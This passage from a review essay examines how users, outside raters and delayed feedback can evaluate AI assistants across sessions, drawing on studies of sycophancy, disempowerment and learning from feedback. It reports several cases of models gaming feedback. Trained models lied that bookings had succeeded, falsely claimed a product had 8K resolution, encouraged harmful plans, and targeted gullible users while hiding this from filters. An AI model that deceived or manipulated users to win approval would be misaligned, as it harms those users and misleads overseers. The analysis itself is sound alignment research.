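highest possible correlation ≈ √0.27 ≈ 0.52

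So even if the outsiders had measured exactly what the chatters felt, the correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.52. GPT-4, with detailed instructions, reached 0.58, though it also had no stake and had not taken part in the conversations. This suggests that a more consistent rater can close much of the gap using the same transcripts.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examines whether outsiders agree with one another. The researchers had 117 crowd workers rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, scoring each conversation on 18 qualities. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the conversations rather than from the raters' habits and chance. For a single rating, that share was 30% for satisfaction, 15% for rapport and 12% for how human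 the recommender seemed. Averaging the scores of about five raters raised these figures to 69%, 47% and 41%.

The ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again also rose and fell together so closely that they amounted to a single judgement. A developer who added a question about trust to a rater's form would learn little from it. Five strangers may also agree that a conversation went well when the person in it felt ignored. The study had no ratings from the people who wanted a film, so it cannot show whether the raters' shared impression was right.

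Private knowledge can make writers and outsiders judge the same text differently, even when neither has a stake in the judgement. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own posts, and outsiders then labelled the same posts. Agreement between the two groups ranged from 0 (chance) to 0.45. Little depended on the labels for either group, but the writers knew what they had felt.

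Users' own ratings are also unstable. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed nearly a third of their choices the second time.

Few studies compare users' judgements of current assistants with outsiders' judgements. The closest is the test by Hong and colleagues, in which strangers usually picked the reply the user had preferred. They matched users' preferences far better than a correlation of 0.32 would suggest, probably in part because choosing between two replies is easier than giving scores. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) also collected ratings from users and from three outsiders per conversation, but it studied conversational style.

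None of these studies follows reliant users for weeks, but they do show that users and outsiders can disagree a great deal when nobody has anything at stake. Private knowledge and inconsistent rating explain much of that disagreement. The effect of a personal stake on its own has not been measured.

### What having something to lose can add

A stake is still likely to help, because someone who will act on a reply has a reason to read it closely, while a rater has a queue of other conversations to get through. The user also knows how much each possible harm matters. A blind woman about to take a medicine won't regard a wrong word in the description of its label as a small error in an otherwise helpful reply, as a rater might.

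However, having a stake in the reply doesn't give a user a stake in rating it accurately. Marta is worse off if the assistant gives her bad advice, but not if she then presses the wrong rating button. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes training assistants on users' own comparisons, notes that users have no incentive or obligation to judge consistently. They may click on whichever reply appears first to get on with their work.

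A stake can also give people a reason to prefer the wrong reply. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend wants to hear that the friend was unreasonable, and someone who has spent months on a business plan wants to hear that it will work. The more the question matters to them, the more they may want that answer.

### Thumbs up for the wrong conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave users with less control over their own lives. They call this disempowerment and divide it into three kinds: the user's beliefs about reality become distorted, the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, or the user hands it actions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for more.

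Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on each kind of disempowerment, using a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test with only four levels. In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, found in about one conversation in 1,300. Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind.

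The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. These users were rating their own conversations, so they knew their own situation and would live with the results.

In the study, when the transcript suggested that users had already adopted a false belief, they still gave more thumbs up than average. When it suggested that they had acted against their own values, or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't really theirs, they gave far fewer and often expressed regret in the conversation. A personal stake seems to make someone a better judge once they recognise what they have lost. Someone who wrongly comes to believe that his neighbours are spying on him has been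 harmed, but he thinks the assistant helped him discover the truth.

These ratings are weaker evidence than a trial would provide. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less disempowering reply. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers also saw one conversation at a time, so they would have missed a user who regretted a message the following week and never returned to say so. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which they don't consider harmful in itself.

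They then tested whether a reward model would favour the same kind of reply. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering answer, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then selected its top-rated reply from larger and larger sets of these. The share of disempowering replies among those selected barely changed as the sets grew. It should have fallen if the model rated such replies lower than the others, and risen if it rated them higher, as the users did.

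The reward model did better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggested it would, but it did little to push the assistant to improve. Its performance is only a rough guide to how outside raters would judge such replies, since a reward model can learn from several kinds of data. The prompts were also artificial, and the AI grader was unreliable, sometimes giving different grades to identical advice because one version included a phrase like "but you know best".

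### Flattery and the unrepaired quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., Science, 2026) tested whether people prefer replies that make them behave worse. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict they had had with another person with an AI for eight rounds. One version of the AI took their side and the other disapproved of what they had done.

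People whose AI took their side were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. They were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour, by about half a point, or 10%. But they rated the replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

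Unlike an outside rater, these participants knew the history of the quarrel, at least from their own side, and had a relationship at stake. They still preferred the flattering reply, even though it made them less likely to repair the relationship, and many called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so participants got less help with the part of the story they knew least about.

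However, nobody established who was at fault in these real conflicts. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case feeling less apologetic did no harm. The experiment also had no neutral version of the AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the effect of flattery with the effect of disapproval. It measured what people intended to do, not whether they made up with anyone.

The other two experiments are about fault. Cheng and colleagues took dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which voters had found the writer in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. About 1,600 participants imagined themselves as the writer, without knowing the verdict, and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the voters. As before, the flattering reply made people feel more justified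 and less willing to make amends, and they rated it higher.

In this second result, the participants had nothing to lose, but imagining themselves in the dispute was enough to make them prefer flattery. Rating instructions often ask raters to imagine themselves in the user's place. Müller and colleagues told their raters to take the perspective of the person looking for a film, and *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* had outsiders judge each conversation "as if they were the users". An instruction meant to make up for a rater's missing stake could therefore also give the rater the user's bias. To test this, researchers would need another group who judged the same replies as observers, which Cheng and colleagues didn't have.

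### What a detached reader notices

The forum's voters are detached in that they have never met the writer. They hear only the writer's side, yet they often conclude that the writer is in the wrong. Across 2,000 posts where they had reached that verdict, eleven AI models affirmed the writer's behaviour 51% of the time on average. The forum has its own norms and may be harsh, but Cheng and colleagues report that their findings held when they used crowd workers' judgements instead. Raters, however, have to judge what an assistant says to a person rather than what the person did, and faults are harder to spot in a kind, well-written reply.

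Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested how well outsiders do this. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend versions also agreed more often with the user's account of what happened and who was to blame, and less often suggested another way of seeing it. The therapist versions did the opposite.

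The researchers then showed 90 of these replies to 94 American adults, who didn't know which role had produced which reply. They rated the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, and answered specific questions about what each reply did. Two people with clinical training had checked 60 of the same replies and agreed on 30 instances in which a reply endorsed the user's interpretation or moral judgement, or heightened the emotion. The majority of untrained readers caught only 18 of the 30. These readers had no stake in the replies, so detachment alone was not enough to make them notice the other 12.

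With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained readers also found the task difficult. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 on whether a reply was soothing but only 0.40 on whether it endorsed the user's view. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since someone whose partner has treated them badly may need to hear that the treatment was wrong. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected anyone, so the missed instances were not necessarily harmful.

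Untrained outsiders also disagree about whether a reply leaves the user in charge. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers judged 900 replies on how well they supported people's agency, meaning their ability to make and act on their own choices. The typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Ratings by the AI model o3 agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58.

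Detachment removes a motive to prefer the flattering reply, but a rater also has to know what to look for. A trained and detached rater is most likely to do better than the user when the conversation is about someone who isn't there to give their side, when the user is asking for agreement or reassurance, and in some cases where the reply affects how much the user relies on the assistant. At midnight before a deadline, the student wants a finished outline and would mark down a reply that asked for her own three main points. A teacher without the deadline could see the value of asking, but couldn't decide for the student whether she wants to keep the skill of outlining.

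Detachment is much less useful for judging continuity. If an assistant brings up a painful memory, the user is the one who knows whether it was welcome, and a rater's detachment gives no special insight into that. Judging consistency depends mostly on knowing what was said. Anyone who reads weeks 2 and 5 of Marta's conversations side by side can see that the advice about disclosure changed without explanation, whether or not they have a stake in it. A reader with the full record can also see whether the assistant kept its promise to go through her results, though only Marta can say whether she still wants to discuss them.

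Many conversations need more than one of these judges. Suppose the widower's sister complains that he never phones, and he asks the assistant whether she is being unreasonable. One reply agrees that she is, since he is grieving. Another sympathises and asks when they last spoke. He will probably prefer the first, and a detached rater who knows how appealing flattery is will probably prefer the second. But if his sister had stopped speaking to him during his wife's illness, the first reply might be fairer, and a rater who had read only this conversation wouldn't know that. A friend who has known them both for years, and has no stake in which of them is right, could judge the replies better than he or the rater, but even the friend couldn't tell him how much he should put up with to keep his sister in his life.

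## Feedback from users during their own conversations

A developer can learn from users instead of looking for better outside judges. Users know their own situation and cost nothing to recruit. In-situ feedback is any signal from users during or right after their own real session. Users may give it on purpose, by clicking a thumbs-down or typing a correction, or the developer may infer it from what they do next.

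Users often give feedback during their own conversations. Much of the research on it uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. For the Meta paper *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat's user messages. About 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback.

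### What each signal can register

The table shows whether five common signals could reveal a failure to meet each cross-session need. Leaving means abandoning a session or the assistant altogether, and returning means starting another session later.

| Signal | Continuity | Consistency | Follow-through | Healthy reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | If the user notices the gap | If the user remembers the earlier advice | Rarely, since a forgotten promise leaves no reply to click on | Poorly, since users may like what makes them reliant |
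| Rewording a request | Sometimes, if the user adds the forgotten fact | Rarely | Rarely | No |
| Correcting the assistant | Yes, if the user notices | Yes, if the user notices | Yes, if the user remembers the promise | Occasionally, as in "stop writing it for me" |
| Leaving | Possibly, but without the reason | Possibly, but without the reason | Possibly, but without the reason | Ambiguous, since the user may need less help |
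| Returning | No, since users also return after failures | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason | Ambiguous, since both kinds of reliance bring users back |

Corrections are the most useful feedback because they can explain what went wrong. If Marta writes "not Monday, I told you about my medicine", the developer learns about a failure that no rater of that session could have found. But she has to notice the failure first, and in week 4 she didn't.

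Even when a user notices a failure, the complaint can count against the wrong reply. Suppose that in week 7 Marta writes, "You said we'd go through my results." Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, treat feedback as applying to the assistant's most recent reply, and acknowledge that users sometimes mean an earlier one. Marta's most recent reply from the assistant might be a good cover letter. The failure was the assistant's silence at the end of the month, which left no reply to mark down.

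### When the user comes back

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. The post adds that spending less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked.

Repeated use is some evidence that an assistant is useful, since people tend to abandon tools that don't help them. But it doesn't show whether the assistant is meeting a need or the person has come to rely on it in an unhealthy way. The blind woman and the widower both open their assistants every day, and a log of their visits doesn't record what the assistant has replaced in their lives.

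A developer that rewards an assistant when users return can also end up rewarding the less helpful reply. In the earlier example of ambiguous text messages, one user asked for reassurance every day and accounted for 30 of the month's 75 conversations. If the assistant pointed out the pattern and she then asked half as often, the total would fall to 60. Companies often run A/B tests, which give each version of a product to a different group of users. Such a test would show a 20% drop in conversations for the version that helped her.

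Not returning is equally ambiguous. Marta might stop using the assistant because she has found a job or because she has given up on its advice.

### Turning complaints into training data

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed an early method for turning such signals into comparisons. They had GPT-4 search 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision or complaints about factual errors. GPT-4 found at least one sign in about 13% of the conversations. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 1 is perfect agreement.

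When a user seemed dissatisfied, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted. The conversation up to the disappointing reply became the prompt, and that reply was the rejected one. GPT-4 then wrote a preferred reply, using the summary and an instruction to be safe. This produced 20,281 pairs of replies. In another version of the dataset, the model being trained wrote both replies. The researchers trained three small open models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

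Training on real users' complaints raised the length-adjusted win rate of Phi 3, one of the three models, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general requests. Training it on a standard dataset of GPT-4's preferences raised the rate to 32.5%, so the advantage of users' complaints was fairly small. For Qwen 2, another of the three, GPT-4's preferences worked slightly better in the version where GPT-4 wrote the replies.

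GPT-4 judged two versions of Llama 3 on 540 held-out requests from WildChat. The version trained on users' complaints beat the version trained on GPT-4's preferences 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. It won 50.8% when GPT-4 received a checklist of the user's wishes. GPT-4 had also identified the complaints and written the preferred replies. The researchers wanted to learn what most people prefer, so they chose test cases in which the user's wishes resembled those of many others. The test therefore provides little evidence about people with unusual needs.

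Complaints about an earlier session raise a further problem. If Marta objects that she has already told the assistant about her Mondays, the preferred reply would recommend Thursday, but nothing in a prompt containing only the current conversation would support that choice. A model trained on enough such examples might learn to guess at facts it doesn't have. To teach it to use what it remembers, the developer would need to include the relevant memory in the prompt.

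### Adding a profile of the user

Jin and colleagues partly address this by grouping WildChat's conversations by user. A language model reads each user's history and writes a short profile of their preferences. The researchers use this profile, which they call a persona, in two ways.

In user-guided rewrites, the model finds a reply that led the user to try again with feedback, and uses that feedback to revise the reply. The researchers discard revisions that a reward model scores lower than the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training then favours the remaining revisions over the originals, with the persona included in the prompt. User-based rewards also work for requests without feedback. The model writes 64 replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies become a training pair.

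To test the training, Jin and colleagues took 100 users with at least ten conversations each and set aside each user's last five. OpenAI's o3 read the earlier conversations and judged whether the user would prefer Llama-3.1-8B's reply or ChatGPT's original. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training. When it answered with a persona available, it won 54.9% after training on rewrites and 52.5% after training on user-based rewards.

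Much of that improvement did not require knowing the user, since training with a reward model that ignored the persona brought the win rate to 48.4%. The persona mattered more when o3 judged only how well a reply suited the individual. On that measure, the model trained with user-based rewards won 62.3% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the model trained with rewards that ignored the persona. Ten people also judged 50 replies each and preferred the two trained versions to the original Llama model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But the users never judged the new replies, so both tests relied on outsiders to guess what those users would like.

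The personas carry information from one session to the next, unlike ordinary ratings. Jin and colleagues looked most closely at preferences about expertise, detail, tone and structure, and a profile of that sort could easily leave out Marta's medicine. The method also learned more from 1,268 people with a few interactions each than from the same amount of data from ten heavy users. This finding is useful for building a general assistant, but it gives developers little reason to study a few reliant users closely.

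### Learning directly from the next message

A 2026 method does without both the reward model and the rewritten replies. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's next message and calculate how likely it would then have been to write each word of its original reply. For each word, or fragment of a word, the training signal is:

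signal = log(probability after seeing the user's next message / probability before seeing it)

Suppose a user asks for only a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. If the complaint lowers the model's probability for an unnecessary word from 50% to 10%, the signal is log(0.2), or about −1.6, and training makes that word less likely next time. Words that the complaint makes more likely get a positive signal.

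Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 conversations. All four improved on AlpacaEval 2, by 0.9 to 8.2 points. The model that improved most got slightly worse at hard mathematics and coding requests. The researchers also found that models could adapt to individual preferences over time, but tested this with simulated users.

This method uses more of what the user wrote than a thumbs-down does, but it still uses only the next message as feedback. In longer conversations, Kleine Buening and colleagues kept only the last five messages before the reply. A user may well reply "thanks" to advice that leads to a bad interview a week later.

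### How much of the feedback is noise

Liu and colleagues found reasons to distrust feedback drawn from users' conversations. In WildChat and a second collection, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of these and found users praising the assistant for complying when it should have refused. Automatic detection of feedback was also poor. On conversations that the researchers had labelled in full, GPT-4o mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none.

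Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini replace thousands of replies that had drawn complaints, once after seeing the complaint and once by answering the request from scratch. With data from WildChat, using the complaints raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, which has short questions, from 5.77 to 6.32. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, the score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. They suggest that training a model to infer unspoken wishes may make it worse at following detailed instructions.

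Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is better than such results suggest and that the tests miss its value. They introduced errors into 500 good answers, in four ways, and asked models to repair them with or without simulated feedback. The simulated feedback raised the success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. Feedback from real conversations raised the rates from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%.

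The researchers then asked an AI judge to compare the two attempts in cases that a model had repaired only with the help of feedback. On the real conversations, the judge preferred the repaired reply in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge saw the request and both replies but not the feedback, much like a rater without the user's history. These figures are rough because the automatic check on whether a reply had fixed a real user's problem agreed only weakly with human annotators, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

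Jin and colleagues' rewrites improved the model by 23.4 points in the test on individual users' conversations when reward models filtered the examples, but by only 2.5 points without filtering. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, however, filtering also carries a risk, because a reward model that can't recognise a good correction may discard some of the feedback that only the user could have given.

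Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question, such as a user's late request for a pasta recipe to be vegan. Only 47.9% of the real feedback passed this test. The rule makes sense for training a general assistant, but it would exclude Marta's complaint about Monday. To use that complaint, a developer would have to train the assistant to consider each user's circumstances, rather than to prefer Thursdays for everyone.

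### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o to all users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

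The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and people who tried it in an A/B test liked it. None of the company's launch checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well.

Four employees told the New York Times that users given the faulty model in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The return rate, which looks beyond a single session, therefore favoured the same model as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a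 Slack channel to discuss it.

Complaints came quickly once the update reached everyone. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was itself one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. In its fuller account, it committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. By August it had changed how it used feedback, but it did not describe the change. The commercial reasons to value frequent use remained. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in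 October set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The episode shows that feedback from real users can support the release of a model that a developer soon has to withdraw. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

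### When a few users reward harmful replies

The GPT-4o update made the assistant more flattering towards users in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on feedback could instead make a model behave harmfully towards only a few people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

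For example, simulated users disliked hearing that the assistant had failed to book a trip, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted approval for plans such as taking drugs or stealing, and the assistant learned to encourage those plans.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward this encouragement. Descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. In a separate check, the researchers found that it could learn this even when the users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

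Outside raters have an advantage over users because the assistant usually knows nothing about them and so can't adapt to their weaknesses. Users who rate their own conversations lose this protection as the assistant's memory improves. In the example of ambiguous text messages, an assistant could remember that someone asks about them every day, notice that she likes reassurance, and learn to reassure her in particular.

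Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety training, but the harmful behaviour persisted even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none when only 2% of users rewarded harm.

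The same paper reports similar harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But the researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and built in their tendency to reward harm. They don't know how many real people would reward it, or whether those people would do so consistently enough for a model to learn from. The GPT-4o update doesn't settle this either, since OpenAI did not report that the model had learned to single out particular users.

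### Who clicks and who has left

The people who give feedback are not a random sample of users. Shi and colleagues warn that users in *WildFeedback* were about twice as likely to comment when dissatisfied, so the dataset may overrepresent a critical minority. Methods that learn from the user's next message also miss anyone who doesn't send one. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to leave out about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the collection they used because these had no follow-up. Some of those users had probably got what they wanted, but others may have given up after a useless answer.

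This matters even more over several weeks, because dissatisfied users may leave. Suppose 100 people rely on an assistant that serves 60 of them well and repeatedly forgets what the other 40 have told it. If 30 of those 40 leave, a survey of current users would show satisfaction rising from 60% to 86% (60 of 70), even though the assistant hadn't improved. The survey would also miss the people who left, who could best describe the problem.

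A developer can avoid that mistake by following the original 100 people rather than whoever is still using the assistant. It would then see that 30 had left, but not which of them had found a job, switched to another assistant or stopped asking for help altogether. Their last sessions may not show that either, so the developer would have to contact them.

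## Feedback gathered days or weeks later

Delayed feedback is a judgement or measurement taken days or weeks after a session, once some of the consequences have appeared. Marta, for example, would have judged the advice to take the Monday interview more harshly after the interview than before it, but a developer would have to go back and ask her. Of the proposed remedies, delayed feedback comes closest to recording cross-session needs directly. But it is slow and expensive, and it rarely shows which of many replies affected the outcome.

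### Simulating the outcome

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) avoids the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate what would happen after a conversation, then showed the judge this outcome before asking for feedback.

Their main test involves a shopping assistant. In one example, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop sells three sets, and only the assistant can see their features. Set A costs $1,860, set C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Set B costs $1,010, but the assistant isn't told its resolution. An assistant trained on feedback from the end of the conversation claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

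The training data for the hindsight version came from a procedure with four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides which item to buy, if any.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, reveals whether the item has the feature the customer needed.
3. A judge who has seen both the conversation and the outcome compares two such shopping trips and picks the better service.
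4. The assistant trains on these picks in the usual way.

Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, the judge and the world model. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task.

The method works because the world model isn't given the assistant's sales talk. An assistant can raise a customer's hopes by exaggerating, and a judge who sees only those hopes will reward it. But exaggerating doesn't improve set B's screen, so it brings no reward once the judge has seen the outcome. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said.

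Liang and colleagues measured how well customers did with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so set C scores 1 and set A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. When they trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have released the assistant trained on immediate feedback.

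They then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked the assistant about the items and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the item met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
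| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally. A rater who read the same conversations would probably have done no better.

However, the whole study took about five minutes, so the "later" judgement came moments after the first, and nobody spent their own money or lived with a television. The assistant's product information already contained the outcome, so a rater with that information could have caught the false claim without hindsight. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judges need to know the facts, but weaker evidence about consequences that take weeks to develop.

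In one simulated failure, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned one at $950 but not another at $770 that also had them. The customer bought the $950 machine, found that its racks adjusted, and had no reason to complain. The simulation revealed only what happened with the item the customer bought. Real hindsight has the same limit, since Marta never finds out after her interview how Thursday would have gone.

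Slow consequences also need a long simulation. Liang and colleagues prove that a judge's comparison approaches one based on the full consequences as the simulated period grows. The part that the simulation leaves out can change the comparison by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of later steps the judge sees, γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst values a single step can have. Suppose each week is worth between 0 and 1 to a user and counts 90% as much as the previous week, so the total is at most 10. A simulation of the first four weeks (N = 3, counting from zero) leaves out up to 6.6 of those 10 points, while one that covers half a year leaves out up to about 0.6. A student could take months to notice that she can no longer start an essay alone, whereas almost everything that matters about a television's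 resolution is clear at once.

A world model can simulate only what it has the means to predict. In a separate check, Llama's preferences matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten shopping scenarios, and 95% of its actions matched theirs. No comparable check exists for whether a widower will phone his sister. With information about Marta's medicine, the world model could predict a tiring Monday, but without her history it would probably simulate a well-rested candidate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations with several stages will need simulations that adapt to the person and circumstances.

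### Asking again when an email arrives

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked real users to rate their AI conversations and reconsider those ratings later. Their browser extension, BITE, works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When a conversation falls into one of nine categories, such as travel, job applications or homework, BITE opens a small window for the user to rate it. It then checks the user's Gmail for a message that seems related. For example, if someone asks for holiday ideas and later opens a booking confirmation, BITE shows the original conversation again and asks whether it influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate it differently.

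Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Quality | Changed ratings | Went up | Went down | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
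| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

Every quality was rated worse on average the second time, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and barely so. Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. The clarity figures also show how little data there was. If 29 separate ratings were each equally likely to rise or fall, all 29 would fall by chance less than once in 200 million times. A p-value of 0.068 makes sense only if the test effectively compared a few people who each gave many ratings.

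The interviews help explain why people changed their minds. One participant, an estate agent, confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and one of them then pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers on the topic. In both cases, the later judgement drew on information that neither the user nor a rater had at the time.

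Not every change was an improvement in judgement, though. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with them. That awareness may be useful, but it came from taking part in the study. Gebreegziabher and colleagues add that hindsight bias could explain some revisions, since advice that turned out badly can seem obviously bad in retrospect.

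BITE tests feedback delayed by days, not weeks of reliance on an assistant. Homework made up 69% of the captured conversations, and job applications, fitness and relationships were rare. Two weeks is long enough to find out that a hotel costs more than the assistant claimed, but too short to find out whether a student still writes well without help.

The email trigger also misses many consequences. BITE counts the different words that appear in both the email and the conversation, divides by the number of different words in the two combined, and asks for a second rating only if the result exceeds 0.5. Suppose an employer rejects Marta in an email with 40 different words, and her conversation about the interview contains 300. Even if every word of the email appeared in the conversation, the score would be 40/300, or 0.13. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap can miss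 related events. A better matching method could catch Marta's rejection, but it couldn't help with the widower, because a phone call he doesn't make produces no email.

### Trials, real use and simulated users

Researchers have to follow groups of people to learn about needs that develop over weeks. Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of collecting such data, each of which makes up for a weakness in another.

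| Design | Main strength | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Shows whether a particular behaviour of the assistant causes a change | People drop out, may act differently when they know someone is recording them, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study of real use | Follows people's own conversations about their own problems, sometimes for a long time | Other events can explain any change, companies hold most of the data, and people may reveal more than they agreed to share |
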